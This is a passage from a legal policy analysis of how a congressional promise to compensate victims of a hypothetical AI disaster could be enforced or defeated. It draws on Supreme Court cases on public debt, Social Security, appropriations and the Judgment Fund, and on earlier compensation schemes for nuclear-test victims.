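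Hughes read the clause more broadly than its origin required, applying it to later bonds and taking the "validity" of the debt to cover "whatever concerns the integrity of the public obligations". But he called the clause "confirmatory" of a principle he had already found in the borrowing power, so he would probably have reached the same result without it.

Whether the clause could help AI victims depends on what counts as public debt. *Beyond Balanced Budgets, Fourteenth Amendment Style* (Abramowicz 1997) argued that the clause covers more than bonds. According to Point of Order's summary, Abramowicz defines a debt as any sum due under a certain and express agreement. That would include money the government owes under a contract, but possibly not money it has promised unilaterally and received nothing for. An insurance policy for AI victims would therefore probably qualify, while the bare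 pledge probably would not.

The blog Point of Order objects that an earlier draft protected "debts or obligations" and the final text protects only debts. The next sentence of the final text lists obligations and claims separately, so the drafters seem to have known the difference. Abramowicz agrees that they left obligations out on purpose, but he thinks sums owed under a contract are still debts. Point of Order treats the question as open. The clause's reference to pensions complicates it further, because Brandeis later called pensions gratuities. The two can be reconciled if a pension payment already due is a debt and next year's pension is still a gratuity, but the clause does not contain this distinction.

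The two also disagree about what it means to question a debt. Abramowicz would include both open repudiation and conduct that endangers repayment, partly because the drafters replaced the word "inviolable" with "shall not be questioned". Point of Order replies that someone who manages money recklessly may become unable to pay without ever disputing the debt. On that narrower view, a Congress that acknowledged what it owed AI victims but said it could not afford to pay might not violate the clause. The blog adds that the drafters expected the clause to influence the consciences of later legislators and would not have imagined judges enforcing it. Abramowicz does not ask judges to enforce it either, because doing so would create uncertainty.

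Most recent writing on the clause concerns the debt limit, the statutory ceiling on federal borrowing. Stuart McCommas titled his 2013 study of the original public meaning of section 4 *Forgotten but Not Lost*, but disputes over the limit have since made the clause much less obscure. Clarke (2024) notes that President Biden cited the clause in asserting that the limit would be unconstitutional. *The Debt Ceiling Does Not Put a Ceiling on Debt* (2014), on the blog Dorf on Law, argues that the clause forbids the president to obey the ceiling. Rosenthal (2024) reads the clause more narrowly. He thinks it probably prohibits default on the national debt, but lets the president keep paying bondholders by reducing or halting other spending. If he is right, a payment to AI victims that did not count as public debt would be among the first things a president could stop.

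Some writers would count much more as protected debt. Point of Order's *The Public Debt Clause* (2011) criticises a proposed presidential speech that would have treated Social Security this way, and says that even Abramowicz does not hold that position. Joukov (2025), by contrast, argues that the debt can be questioned in more than one way and that the clause favours balanced budgets. A judge who accepted that argument might see an unlimited promise to AI victims as a threat to the public debt rather than part of it.

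### Social Security and the power to amend

Millions of Americans depend on Social Security, a government promise that is neither a bond nor a contract. Workers and their employers pay a tax towards it, and the law entitles workers to benefits when they retire. Ephram Nestor, who had come from Bulgaria in 1913, tested this promise in court. He and his employers paid into the system from 1936 to 1955, and he qualified for a pension in November 1955. The next year the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, when membership was legal. A 1954 law ended the benefits of people deported on that ground.

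In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cut by five votes to four. Justice John Marshall Harlan contrasted Nestor with the holder of an annuity, who pays premiums and gains a right to a regular income in return. Social Security benefits depend on a worker's earnings record, not on how much tax the worker paid, and the system has to last indefinitely through unpredictable economic changes. Harlan thought that treating benefits as accrued property would take away the flexibility the programme needed. Congress had also reserved the right to "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of the Act.

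Nestor still had a little protection, because Congress could not cut off benefits through a "patently arbitrary classification" with no rational justification. But the Court easily found a justification, since a pensioner living abroad would not spend the money in the American economy.

Justice Hugo Black dissented, relying on *Lynch*. He wrote that people who pay for insurance do not think they are paying for "flexibility and boldness". He accepted that Congress could close the scheme to new members and even stop increasing what it owed existing ones, but did not think it could take away benefits they had already earned. His distinction would be sensible for AI victims too, but it did not persuade the majority.

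The Congressional Research Service (2014) describes Social Security as a statutory entitlement, which means that beneficiaries have a legal right to the benefits in the Act but Congress may still change the Act. This reserved power to amend can defeat even a written agreement. In a 1986 case that the Social Security Administration summarises, California had agreed to bring its public employees into the system and kept a right to withdraw them. The Supreme Court let Congress abolish that right because the Act had given California notice that Congress might amend such agreements. A drafter who wants AI victims to have a firm promise should therefore leave out such a reservation. The soldiers' policies in *Lynch* were subject to later amendments of the statute, but Brandeis found that Congress had reserved no power to reduce the benefits.

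*Flemming* is less clear about money already due. The 1954 law stopped Nestor's pension only for the months after officials learned of his deportation, and did not require him to return earlier payments. Harlan's reasoning was broader than those facts. He rejected the idea that the Constitution forbids "every defeasance" of accrued benefits, which leaves open the possibility that it forbids some. An AI victim whose house burned down in 2034 has already suffered the loss, so the claim resembles a pension payment already due more than a future one.

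### When Congress changes the rules

In the 1980s, federal regulators made promises to buyers who agreed to rescue failing savings and loan associations (thrifts), which took deposits and financed homes. The federal corporation that insured the deposits did not have enough money to close all the insolvent thrifts, so regulators encouraged healthy thrifts and outside investors to take them over. If a buyer took on, say, $100 million of a thrift's debts and received assets worth $80 million, regulators let it record the $20 million gap as an asset called supervisory goodwill and count that asset towards the capital reserves the law required.

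In 1989 Congress stopped thrifts from counting goodwill in this way. Three thrifts sued for breach of contract. The government had seized and liquidated two of them for lacking capital. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government was liable for damages, although the majority disagreed on the reasons.

The government first relied on the unmistakability doctrine, under which courts read a contract as giving up a sovereign power only if it does so in unmistakable terms. In an earlier case, an Indian tribe had leased land to oil companies in return for royalties. The lease did not mention taxes, so the tribe could still tax the oil. The government argued that its agreements with the thrifts likewise had not clearly given up Congress's power to change capital rules.

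Justice David Souter, writing for a plurality, thought the doctrine did not apply. The thrifts wanted the government to pay for the losses the 1989 law had caused them, not to exempt them from it, so enforcing the contract would leave Congress's power intact. Souter borrowed Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of a person who makes a binding promise that it will rain tomorrow. That person cannot control the weather but takes the risk that it will stay dry. Perry had similarly argued that the government accepted the risk of a weaker dollar in the gold clause and was now trying to pass it back to the lender.

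Justice Antonin Scalia found this reading too convenient, because almost any contract about the future makes someone liable if things turn out differently. He applied the doctrine and found the promise clear enough to satisfy it. Justice Stephen Breyer joined Souter but, according to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*, did not think the doctrine was meant to displace the ordinary rules of contract interpretation. A drafter cannot know which approach a future Court would follow, so an AI policy should state plainly that the government will pay even if a later statute changes or ends the programme.

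The government's other defence, the sovereign acts doctrine, rests on its two roles as a contractor and a lawmaker. If it agrees to deliver goods by rail and then stops all rail traffic in an emergency, the doctrine may excuse the late delivery, just as a private company might be excused if someone else stopped the trains. But the law has to be "public and general". Souter and two other justices thought the 1989 law failed this test because one of its substantial effects was to release the government from its own bad bargains. These three and a fourth justice also thought the defence would have failed even if the law had passed the test, because both sides had known that capital rules might change and the contracts had put that risk on the government.

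A 2035 law that cancelled AI policies by name would clearly fail these tests. A law that limited all federal disaster payments during a severe recession would be harder to judge, which is another reason for a policy to state who bears the risk of later legislation. Souter wrote that Congress has "some capacity" to bind later Congresses by creating vested rights, citing *Perry* and *Lynch*, but he admitted that the extent of this capacity "remains somewhat obscure".

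### Three versions of the AI promise

Under these cases, the likely outcome of the test case depends on how Congress words the promise in 2027. The statute might only pledge that Congress "will" compensate victims. It might create an entitlement by stating that the United States "shall pay" every valid claim above the cap. Or it might authorise an official to sign insurance policies with developers, who would pay premiums, and to name future victims as the beneficiaries. For each version, the table gives the likely effect of an express repeal in 2031, before the disaster, and in 2035, after it.

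| Form of the promise | Repeal in 2031 | Repeal in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare pledge | Ends it | Almost certainly ends it |
| Statutory entitlement | Ends it | Probably ends it, but victims have an arguable case |
| Insurance policy still in force | Stops new policies; existing ones should survive | Victims keep their right, but Congress may close the courts |

The bare pledge is even weaker than the pensions in *Lynch*, because it does not grant anyone a benefit. There is also no contract to enforce. Victims could argue that they gave up their claims above the cap in exchange for the pledge, but Congress took those claims away by statute, without the victims' agreement. After a repeal, their better argument would be against the cap itself.

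For the entitlement, what matters most is the date of accrual, when the facts that entitle a person to payment are complete. Before the disaster, nobody has a qualifying loss, and Congress can repeal the entitlement like any other programme. Afterwards, the general rule that a repeal preserves existing liabilities would protect victims from a careless or silent repeal. If Congress expressly cancelled those liabilities, victims would have to rely on the Constitution, and *Flemming* is a serious obstacle. The government would argue that they had paid nothing and had no contract, and that saving $270 billion was a rational aim. Victims could reply that Nestor lost only future payments, while their losses were complete. They might win, but any valuation of the entitlement should allow for the chance that they would lose.

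Claims also accrue at different times for different people. Someone infected in 2034 who first falls ill in 2039 might have no accrued claim if Congress repealed the entitlement in 2035. A policy could avoid this problem by covering any loss from a disaster that occurs during its term, however late the loss appears.

The insurance policy is the closest to *Lynch*. The plaintiffs in that case were beneficiaries, not the soldiers who had paid the premiums, so AI victims would not need to have paid for the cover themselves. It also would not matter if the premiums were too low to cover the expected losses. After the disaster, a repeal could not cancel what the government owed under the policy.

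A repeal before the disaster is less certain to fail. The soldiers in *Lynch* had become disabled long before Congress acted, so the decision did not concern policies on which nobody yet had a claim. Its reasoning should still cover such policies, since Brandeis treated any valid contract as property, and in *Winstar* the government owed damages for breaking promises about the future. But the policy has to last until the disaster. If it runs for one year at a time, the Congress of 2031 can decline to renew it, and there will be no contract to breach in 2034.

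The developers could also agree with Congress to undo the promise. Under ordinary American contract law, the parties to a contract can usually change a promise to a third person until that person agrees to it, relies on it or sues on it. In 2031 the future victims don't know who they are, so they can't do any of these things. A Congress that wanted to save money could offer to refund the premiums and leave the liability cap in place, and many developers would accept. The policy should therefore bar the parties from reducing the victims' rights without replacing the cover, and the statute should end the cap if the cover ends.

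Even with all these terms in place, Congress could still use its 1935 method in 2035, acknowledging the debt while withdrawing consent to suits and forbidding the Treasury to pay more than a fraction of each claim. *Lynch* suggests that this would be constitutional, at least if Congress did not deny that it owed the rest. Souter's opinion in *Winstar* points slightly the other way. He remarked in a footnote that the government could not cancel a contract by passing a statute that made it unenforceable. But he was discussing the contractual right, and he did not overrule what Brandeis had written in *Lynch* about the remedy.

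## From a legal right to a payment

Even if a victim's right to payment survives repeal, an official still needs legal permission to send the money. The Constitution's Appropriations Clause allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law", and this limit applies to judges as well as officials.

Charles Richmond, a Navy welder in San Diego, retired in 1981 because of poor eyesight. He drew a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. Pensioners lost their pension if they earned at least 80 percent of their old job's current pay for two consecutive years. In 1982 Congress reduced the two years to one. When Richmond had a chance to work overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing his pension. The specialist told him the old rule and gave him an out-of-date form. Richmond earned too much and lost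 six months' pension, worth $3,993.

In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to make the government pay Richmond. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that Congress had appropriated the pension fund only for benefits provided by statute, and the statute denied Richmond the benefit he claimed. If officials could commit the Treasury by giving wrong advice, they would gain the control over public money that the Appropriations Clause gives to Congress. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought the Clause was irrelevant. In his view, Congress appropriates money for whole programmes, and the dispute was only about the rules of one of them.

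After the disaster in the test case, a president might well visit the victims and promise to pay everyone in full. Under *Richmond*, that promise would give them no basis for a lawsuit. Even a court's finding that the government owed money was once not enough to secure payment. Kennedy cited an 1851 decision, *Reeside v. Walker*. Mary Reeside held such a finding as executrix of James Reeside's estate, and she asked for an order to enter the debt in the Treasury's books. The Court replied that the entry would not help her because Congress had appropriated no money to pay the claim.

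### The route around an appropriations committee

People who won large judgments against the government used to wait for Congress to approve the money, which it usually did. In *Glidden v. Zdanok* (1962), Justice John Marshall Harlan cited a study that found only 15 refusals in 70 years.

In 1956 Congress made most of these votes unnecessary by creating the Judgment Fund. The Congressional Research Service's *The Judgment Fund* (2013) describes it as a permanent, indefinite appropriation, meaning a standing appropriation with no ceiling. At first the fund covered only judgments up to $100,000, but in 1977 Congress extended it to judgments of any size from what is now the Court of Federal Claims. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Judgment Fund Fact Sheet* (2026), the fund paid about $60 billion in 113,969 payments between 2008 and 2025. The $270 billion in the test case is four and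 a half times that total.

A claimant can therefore get paid without the help of an appropriations committee, in three steps:

1. Congress passes a statute that commands payment.
2. The government doesn't pay, and the claimant sues in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act of 1887, which gives the government's consent to many suits for money.
3. The claimant wins a final judgment, and the Treasury pays it from the Judgment Fund.

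Most of the difficulty is in the first step. The Tucker Act gives nobody a right to money, so the claimant has to find that right in another law that a court can fairly interpret as "mandating compensation". Kennedy made the same point about the Judgment Fund, which he said was not "an all-purpose fund for judicial disbursement". The bare pledge would probably fail this test, like the Price-Anderson language it is modeled on, but a law that said "The Secretary shall pay" would probably pass.

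### Maine Community Health Options

The best evidence that the route works comes from health insurance. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created online markets where insurers had to accept every applicant, and insurers had little data on how much those customers would cost. To persuade them to take part, Congress promised to share their profits and losses from 2014 to 2016 through the Risk Corridors programme.

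Under the statute's formula, an insurer bore any excess of up to 3 percent over its expected costs. The government covered half of the excess between 3 and 8 percent, and 80 percent of anything above 8 percent. If costs that should have been $100 million came to $115 million, the government owed half of $5 million plus 80 percent of $7 million, or $8.1 million. Insurers with unexpected profits paid the government on the same scale. The statute said that these insurers "shall pay" the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and that the Secretary "shall pay" insurers with losses. It did not appropriate any money or require payments to insurers to equal payments from them.

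For 2014, profitable insurers owed the government $362 million, and the government owed unprofitable insurers $2.87 billion. Congress then added a rider, a restriction attached to a spending bill, that barred the agency running the programme from using "the funds made available by this Act" for Risk Corridors payments, and it repeated the rider in each of the next two spending bills. The agency continued to acknowledge in writing that it owed the full amounts. By the end, the shortfall exceeded $12 billion and more than a hundred insurers had claims, according to *Holding Congress to Its Word*, a commentary on the litigation.

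Four insurers took their cases to the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled for them eight to one in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020). Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered three questions in her opinion.

Sotomayor first asked whether the government had ever owed the money. The government argued that it owed only what Congress had appropriated, citing the Appropriations Clause and the rule that officials may not promise money Congress has not yet voted. Sotomayor replied that both restrict officials, and that neither stops Congress from creating a debt by statute. Her main precedent was *United States v. Langston* (1886), in which the Court let an official recover the difference between the $7,500 salary Congress had fixed and the smaller amount it later appropriated.

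The appeals court thought the riders had cancelled the debt by implication. Sotomayor disagreed, holding that failing to appropriate enough money does not repeal a duty to pay. These riders closed off one source of funds but left the payment formula unchanged. She contrasted them with stronger wording from earlier cases, in which Congress had "suspended" a payment, barred money from "this or any other Act", or described a smaller sum as "full compensation". Congress had also considered bills to limit Risk Corridors payments to the amount the program collected, but had not passed them.

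That part of the opinion also shows which wording failed and which worked, so the legislators of 2035 could copy the wording that worked if they wanted to avoid paying. But they might be too late. The successful suspensions took effect before the government began to owe the money, and Sotomayor wrote that reading the riders as a repeal would raise "serious questions" about retroactivity. A strongly worded rider passed in 2031, before the disaster, would probably end an AI entitlement, but the same rider passed afterward would invite a constitutional challenge.

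Finally, she held that the insurers could sue under the Tucker Act, partly because the formula compensated them for past losses rather than subsidising future spending. Payments to disaster victims would also compensate for past losses. But the Tucker Act does not apply when a statute has its own detailed system of remedies. An AI statute with a claims office and a special appeal procedure could therefore accidentally prevent victims from suing under the Act, unless it also stated how a successful claimant would be paid.

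Justice Samuel Alito dissented on this last question only. He assumed that the government owed the money but doubted that anyone could sue for it, since Congress had not expressly created a right to sue and the Court had become reluctant to infer such rights from other statutes. He called the result "a massive bailout" for companies that had taken a calculated risk, warned that "shall pay" appears in many other federal laws, and wanted the parties to argue the point again. Sotomayor replied that, by his logic, a mandatory duty to pay would be meaningless. The majority's view is the law, but the AI statute could also meet Alito's objection with one sentence authorising victims to sue for unpaid compensation.

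### How long the insurers waited

Maine Community sued in August 2016, according to Ballotpedia's *Moda Health Plan Inc. v. United States*. The trial judges disagreed, the appeals court ruled for the government in 2018, and the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 27 April 2020. Fed Circuit Blog's *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* lists the formal judgment on 29 May, more than three years and nine months after the suit began. By then another plaintiff, Land of Lincoln, had been out of business for over three years.

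Other insurers had to wait longer. In a *Joint Status Report* (2020) filed three weeks after the decision, the New York insurer Independent Health Benefits Corporation asked for $15,887,180.59, a figure from the government's published calculations. The insurer thought 15 days was enough to confirm the sum, but the government wanted 40 to check what it owed every insurer, look for debts that insurers owed it, and consider whether it had new defences. More than 64 cases were pending. The insurer complained that it could not recover interest for the years before judgment, so the delay cost the government nothing.

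A dollar that arrives four and a half years late is worth about 88 cents at a 3 percent discount rate, and about 65 cents to a business that borrows at 10 percent.

A court may also award less than the formula requires. In a second dispute under the same Act, the government had stopped reimbursing insurers for discounts they had to give poorer customers. Crowell & Moring's *COFC Grants Summary Judgment on Statutory and Implied-in-Fact Contract Claims* (2019), a note by Maine Community's lawyers, reports that their client won in the Court of Federal Claims without a trial. In August 2020 the appeals court agreed that the government owed the money but held that the 2018 awards should be reduced by the extra tax credits insurers had collected after raising their premiums. The government could make a similar argument against AI victims who had already received emergency relief, which would seem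 fair if the relief covered the same losses.

### Six words that would have changed the result

The government told the Court that its duty was "subject to the availability of appropriations". Sotomayor pointed out that the phrase appears in several other provisions of the Affordable Care Act but not in this one. If Congress had included it, the insurers would probably have lost because of the riders. For 2014 they would have been entitled only to their share of the $362 million collected, or about 13 cents on the dollar.

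The appeals court had reached that kind of result in *Greenlee County v. United States* (2007). A statute promised to compensate counties for federal land they could not tax, but made money available "only as provided in appropriation laws". Congress appropriated less than the full amount, and the counties could not recover the rest.

The phrase "subject to the availability of appropriations" is less damaging to a claim under a contract. In *Salazar v. Ramah Navajo Chapter* (2012), tribes had contracted with the government to run schools, police and other services. According to FindLaw's summary, the statute required the government to pay their full support costs, subject to the availability of appropriations. Congress appropriated enough to pay any one tribe in full, but not enough to pay them all. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government owed every tribe the full amount, reasoning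 that a contractor can't be expected to track how an agency divides its budget. In 2015 the appeals court refused to extend this rule to counties whose claims relied on a statute without a contract.

In the test case, suppose the 2027 statute promised that the government "shall pay" victims, subject to the availability of appropriations, and Congress then voted $60 billion. Victims with only a statutory entitlement would have a right to 22 cents on the dollar, so the appropriations phrase could cost them $210 billion. Victims with an insurance policy containing the same phrase could at least argue for full payment.

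### Money already voted

A standing appropriation avoids the lawsuit. In 2000 Congress created a programme for people who had become ill while making nuclear weapons. In the statute, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program*, Congress found that the government had put many of them at risk without their knowledge, and that private insurers had not covered the dangers of their work. Congress authorised an initial $250 million. Once that runs out, the Treasury must transfer whatever more the programme needs "without further appropriation". The compensation fund for uranium miners, by contrast, originally depended on Congress voting enough money.

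The weapons workers also benefit when Congress does nothing. The President can add groups of workers to a special class whose members don't have to prove that radiation caused certain cancers. An addition takes effect 30 days after he reports it to Congress, "unless Congress otherwise provides". Under Price-Anderson, by contrast, victims get nothing above the cap unless Congress acts.

Congress can still repeal the appropriation, though only by passing a new law. The fund cannot pay administrative costs, so a government could leave the compensation money alone but underfund the office that decides claims. Secure funding also doesn't help people who fall outside the definition of a valid claim. A worker with cancer who is outside the special class has to show that the disease was at least as likely as not related to the job, and the statute's list of specified cancers leaves out one common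 form of leukaemia.

It was also an easier promise to make, because the workers were a known group and the government had caused the harm. Nobody in 2027 could estimate with much confidence what an unlimited standing appropriation for AI victims would cost, and its supporters would have to defend whatever number the budget office produced.

A compromise in which Congress creates a special fund with a modest sum in it might leave victims worse off than no fund at all. According to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Judgment Fund*, the Treasury cannot use the Judgment Fund if another source exists to pay an award, "even if the other source does not have enough money". Suppose the AI statute made a $20 billion fund the source of all compensation. Victims who later won judgments for the other $250 billion could find the special fund empty and the Judgment Fund closed to them. A drafter can prevent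 this by stating that the Judgment Fund covers any shortfall.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Appropriations Clause doesn't apply to money until it enters the Treasury. Premiums held in a private trust could therefore also be paid to victims without a vote by Congress.

### How a later government could still refuse

Congress could withdraw its consent to suits, as it did after *Perry*, and leave victims with a right they could not enforce in court. It could also let them sue but forbid the Treasury to pay them from the Judgment Fund. They would then, like Mary Reeside, hold a judgment without the money appropriated to pay it. Congress refused to pay judgments 15 times in 70 years, which suggests that victims would still have a better chance of payment than under a bare pledge. But judgments were much smaller then, and the record might not hold for $270 billion.

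In *Richmond*, Justice Byron White added that a limit on appropriations might be invalid if it violated the Constitution, for example by denying compensation for a taking of property. This argument would help only victims whose claims count as property.

A less conspicuous method is to narrow eligibility. Congress or the claims office could demand stricter proof that the AI model caused a loss, or exclude lost business income. Congress could also offer quick money in return for a signed release, which would let the government pay a fraction of its debt without repudiating any of it. A family living in a motel might reasonably accept 22 cents on the dollar now and give up a lawsuit that could take five years.

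### When the executive will not spend

After Congress votes the money, the president's officials still have to send it. The Congressional Research Service reads the Supreme Court's cases as supporting the view that officials may not refuse to commit funds when Congress has required them to. Three interim orders in 2025 made that principle harder to enforce.

The first two concerned cancelled grants. In April, in *Department of Education v. California*, five justices let the department stop paying for teacher-training programmes while the litigation continued. They thought that the district court probably lacked the power to order payment under a grant agreement, and that such claims belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. In August, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, the Court applied the same reasoning to about $783 million of medical research grants.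 Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote, which sent challenges to the cancellations to the Court of Federal Claims but let challenges to the policy behind them stay in the district court.

AI victims suing for a fixed sum under a "shall pay" statute would go to the Court of Federal Claims. If the claims office adopted an unlawfully narrow rule, they might also need a district court to strike it down. A federal statute stops the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while a suit on the same facts is pending in another court, so the victims could have to bring the two cases one after the other.

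The third order concerned money that the president did not want to spend at all. In late August 2025, President Donald Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request, but this money was due to expire on 30 September, before the 45 days were up. Aid groups sued. On 26 September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion, because the Act probably ruled out suits like theirs. The order was not a final ruling on the law, but the money expired four days later.

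A $60 billion relief package for AI victims would be exposed to the same tactic if Congress appropriated the money for only one year. The Judgment Fund is safer because it never expires, and a victim with a right to payment can sue for the debt itself without enforcing an appropriation. Officials must still ask the Treasury to pay each judgment. If they refused, victims could cite *Kendall v. United States* (1838), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the Postmaster General to credit mail contractors with the full sum Congress had directed.

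The executive can also be too generous. It can settle lawsuits and pay from the Judgment Fund without asking Congress, so a sympathetic president could compensate some AI victims even if Congress objected. In May 2026 the Trump administration announced a $1.8 billion "Anti-Weaponization Fund" for people who claimed that the government had singled them out for political prosecution. A federal judge in Virginia blocked it and extended the block in June, according to the Associated Press's *Judge extends block on Trump's $1.8 billion 'Anti-Weaponization Fund'* (2026). In response to the plan, Samuel Bagenstos proposed reforms of the Judgment Fund in the Center for Law and Public Trust's *Patching Up "America's Deepest Pocket"*. *It's time for Congress to check the Judgment Fund's pockets*, from the watchdog group CREW, also calls for safeguards on settlements. Such reforms may be sensible, but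 a badly drafted limit on large payments could prevent the government from compensating victims of a future AI catastrophe.

### One claimant

Suppose a woman loses an uninsured house worth $500,000 in the 2034 disaster, and the 2027 statute provides that the government "shall pay" valid claims above the cap. The private layers cover a tenth of all losses, so they owe her $50,000 and the government owes her $450,000. Congress votes $60 billion for victims, without requiring them to release their claims, and bars the claims office from spending more. The dates below are guesses, but the length of the lawsuit is based on *Maine Community*.

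| Year | Step | She receives | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | The claims office accepts her claim | Nothing yet | A narrower definition excludes her |
| 2036 | Developers and insurers pay their share | $50,000 | Disputes over the cause delay it |
| 2036 | The claims office divides the $60 billion | $100,000 | The president withholds the money |
| 2037 | She sues for the balance | Nothing yet | Congress withdraws consent to suits |
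| 2041 | The Treasury pays her judgment | $350,000 | Congress closes the Judgment Fund to her |

If every step succeeds, she recovers the whole $500,000. Discounted to 2034 at 3 percent, it is worth about $426,000, or 85 cents for each dollar she lost. At 10 percent it is worth 61 cents. If the last step fails, she is left with about 28 cents at 3 percent. If a standing appropriation paid the government's full share in 2036, she would have 94 cents and would not need a lawyer.

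A claimant has six years to sue under the Tucker Act, so she can't wait indefinitely for Congress to make up the difference. There would also be far more claimants than in the Risk Corridors litigation, which involved about a hundred insurers with specialist lawyers. The Court of Federal Claims has 16 judgeships, so if 270,000 families sued separately, each judge would have nearly 17,000 cases. A class action would help, but in that court people have to opt in, and many victims would never hear that they could. One early ruling on what the statute means would settle most of the legal questions for everyone else, as *Maine Community* did, and the government would then mainly have to check the amounts owed.

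## What happened when similar promises fell due

The earlier examples used invented odds of payment. Real evidence is limited, but in five well-known cases a government had promised, with varying firmness, to cover losses, and a legislature later had to find the money. Two concern American nuclear tests. The others concern the Fukushima disaster, illnesses after the September 11 attacks, and bonds that American states backed without accepting a legal duty to pay.

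### The Marshall Islands

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons at Bikini and Enewetak, two atolls in the Marshall Islands, which it then administered for the United Nations. It moved the people of both atolls away, but in 1954 a hydrogen bomb test dropped fallout on two other atolls where people still lived, Rongelap and Utrik. In the early 1980s about 5,000 islanders sued the US government in the Court of Claims, and some of their claims survived the government's first attempts to have them dismissed.

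The two governments settled before the court reached a decision. Under Section 177 of the Compact of Free Association, the 1986 agreement that governs relations between the two countries, the United States accepted responsibility for the damage and put $150 million into a fund. A new Nuclear Claims Tribunal would decide who should be compensated and how much they should get. In exchange, the settlement ended all claims, "past, present and future", and barred American courts from hearing them. Much like the victims in the AI test case, the islanders gave up lawsuits in return for a limited fund and a chance that Congress would add to it.

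The $150 million Marshall Islands fund was never likely to be enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress*, the plan assumed that the fund would earn 12 percent a year for 15 years, producing $270 million without touching the principal. Of that $270 million, $45.75 million was for the Tribunal's awards, and most of the rest was for the four atolls and their health care. But the fund lost 15 percent of its value in 1987, and by 2001 it had earned only about $160 million.

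People with radiation-linked illnesses did best. By the end of 2004 the Tribunal had awarded just over $87 million to 1,917 of them and paid $71.7 million. It paid in instalments because money was short, and more than 40 percent of these claimants died before they received the full amount.

The awards for land came later, when little money remained. The Tribunal awarded the people of Enewetak $385.9 million in 2000 and the people of Bikini $563.3 million in 2001, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *People of Bikini v. United States*. Each group received two payments totaling about 0.4 percent of its award. At that rate, the victims in the AI test case would share about $1.1 billion of the promised $270 billion. Energy Daily reported that the Tribunal later awarded Rongelap $1.03 billion. The Tribunal ran out of money in 2009. The Marshall Islands government counted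 more than $2.2 billion in unpaid awards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freely Associated States and Issues for Congress* (2024).

The settlement allowed the Marshall Islands to petition Congress for more money if damage came to light that nobody could reasonably have identified in 1986, and if that damage made the settlement "manifestly inadequate". But the same article "does not commit the Congress" to provide any money. The Marshall Islands submitted a petition in September 2000, asking for about $3.3 billion over 50 years. It cited older American records, declassified in the early 1990s, showing that fallout had spread further than the United States had disclosed, and newer safety standards that would make the clean-up more expensive. In 2004 the State Department concluded that these were not changed circumstances under the settlement, so there was no legal basis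 for more money. Congressional committees held hearings in 2005, but by 2009 Congress had not acted on the petition.

The Congressional Research Service considered the Tribunal's general method of valuing lost land reasonable, but thought the Tribunal had probably overstated the losses, partly by relying on rents that the local government had influenced. Richard Thornburgh, a former US Attorney General, reviewed the Tribunal and found that it was reasonably independent and followed procedures much like American ones. Even if the awards to Bikini and Enewetak were twice what they should have been, the islanders had received less than 1 percent of the correct amount.

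In 2006 both groups sued again, arguing that the failure to fund their awards was a taking of property. The appeals court dismissed their cases in January 2009 because the settlement had withdrawn the government's consent to be sued and waived the islanders' right to sue. The judges wrote that their "sense of justice" made it hard to turn the claimants away. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. Congress had closed the courts to the islanders' claims in the settlement, more than a decade before the awards, whereas it closed them to the holders of gold bonds after that dispute began.

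Congress has sometimes paid when it had no obligation to. In 1988 it provided $90 million over five years to resettle Bikini, partly on condition that the islanders drop a pending appeal, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Bikini v. United States* (1988). By 2004 the United States had spent over $500 million on compensation, health care, monitoring and clean-up, about half of it in payments that no law or agreement required.

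A larger sum followed when the United States needed a new agreement. The United States operates a missile test site on Kwajalein, another Marshallese atoll, and competes with China for influence in the region. In 2022 the Marshall Islands called off talks on renewing American economic aid, complaining that the United States had not responded on the nuclear issue. The 2023 agreement included $700 million for a trust fund, and Congress approved the agreement in 2024. The Interior Department's *Assistant Secretary Cantor Announces $372 Million in Compact Funding for Marshall Islands* reported a first payment of $200 million, with the rest due over four years.

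That money is less than a third of the unpaid awards, and it is not only for nuclear victims. The chief Marshallese negotiator, Phillip Muller, said his government wanted to "repurpose" it for citizens who had suffered from American nuclear or other military activities, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Formalizes Agreements With the Marshall Islands* (2023). Survivors were still asking for redress in autumn 2026, when PINA's *Marshall Islands nuclear victims still seek justice 80 years after testing began* (2026) described a United Nations report that found nuclear justice incomplete.

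### Miners and downwinders

The United States also tested nuclear weapons in Nevada, and fallout drifted over parts of Nevada, Utah and Arizona. In the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2025), first passed in 1990 and amended several times since, Congress found that the country "should recognize and assume responsibility" for the harm. The Act offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of the tests and later developed certain cancers, $75,000 to people who had taken part in them, and $100,000 to uranium miners with lung disease. Claimants did not have to prove that radiation had caused their illness. The Attorney General had to pay every approved claim, but only from a trust fund that Congress replenished each year.

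In July 2000 Congress made many more people eligible and ordered the government to pay within six weeks of approving a claim, but it did not provide enough money to do so. According to Justice Department budget figures, the fund had $11.6 million for the 2000 fiscal year, and officials could not pay 232 approved claims worth $19.6 million. Sick people received what amounted to government IOUs instead. The next year's appropriation of $10.8 million was too small to clear even that backlog, and the department expected to approve up to $70.4 million of further claims.

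In July 2001, EHS Today's *Uranium Miners to Get Compensation Checks* reported that Congress was about to cover $31.8 million of these IOUs. The law that followed gave the fund whatever it needed until the end of September. Many claimants had waited most of a year, and those with claims approved early in 2000 had waited longer.

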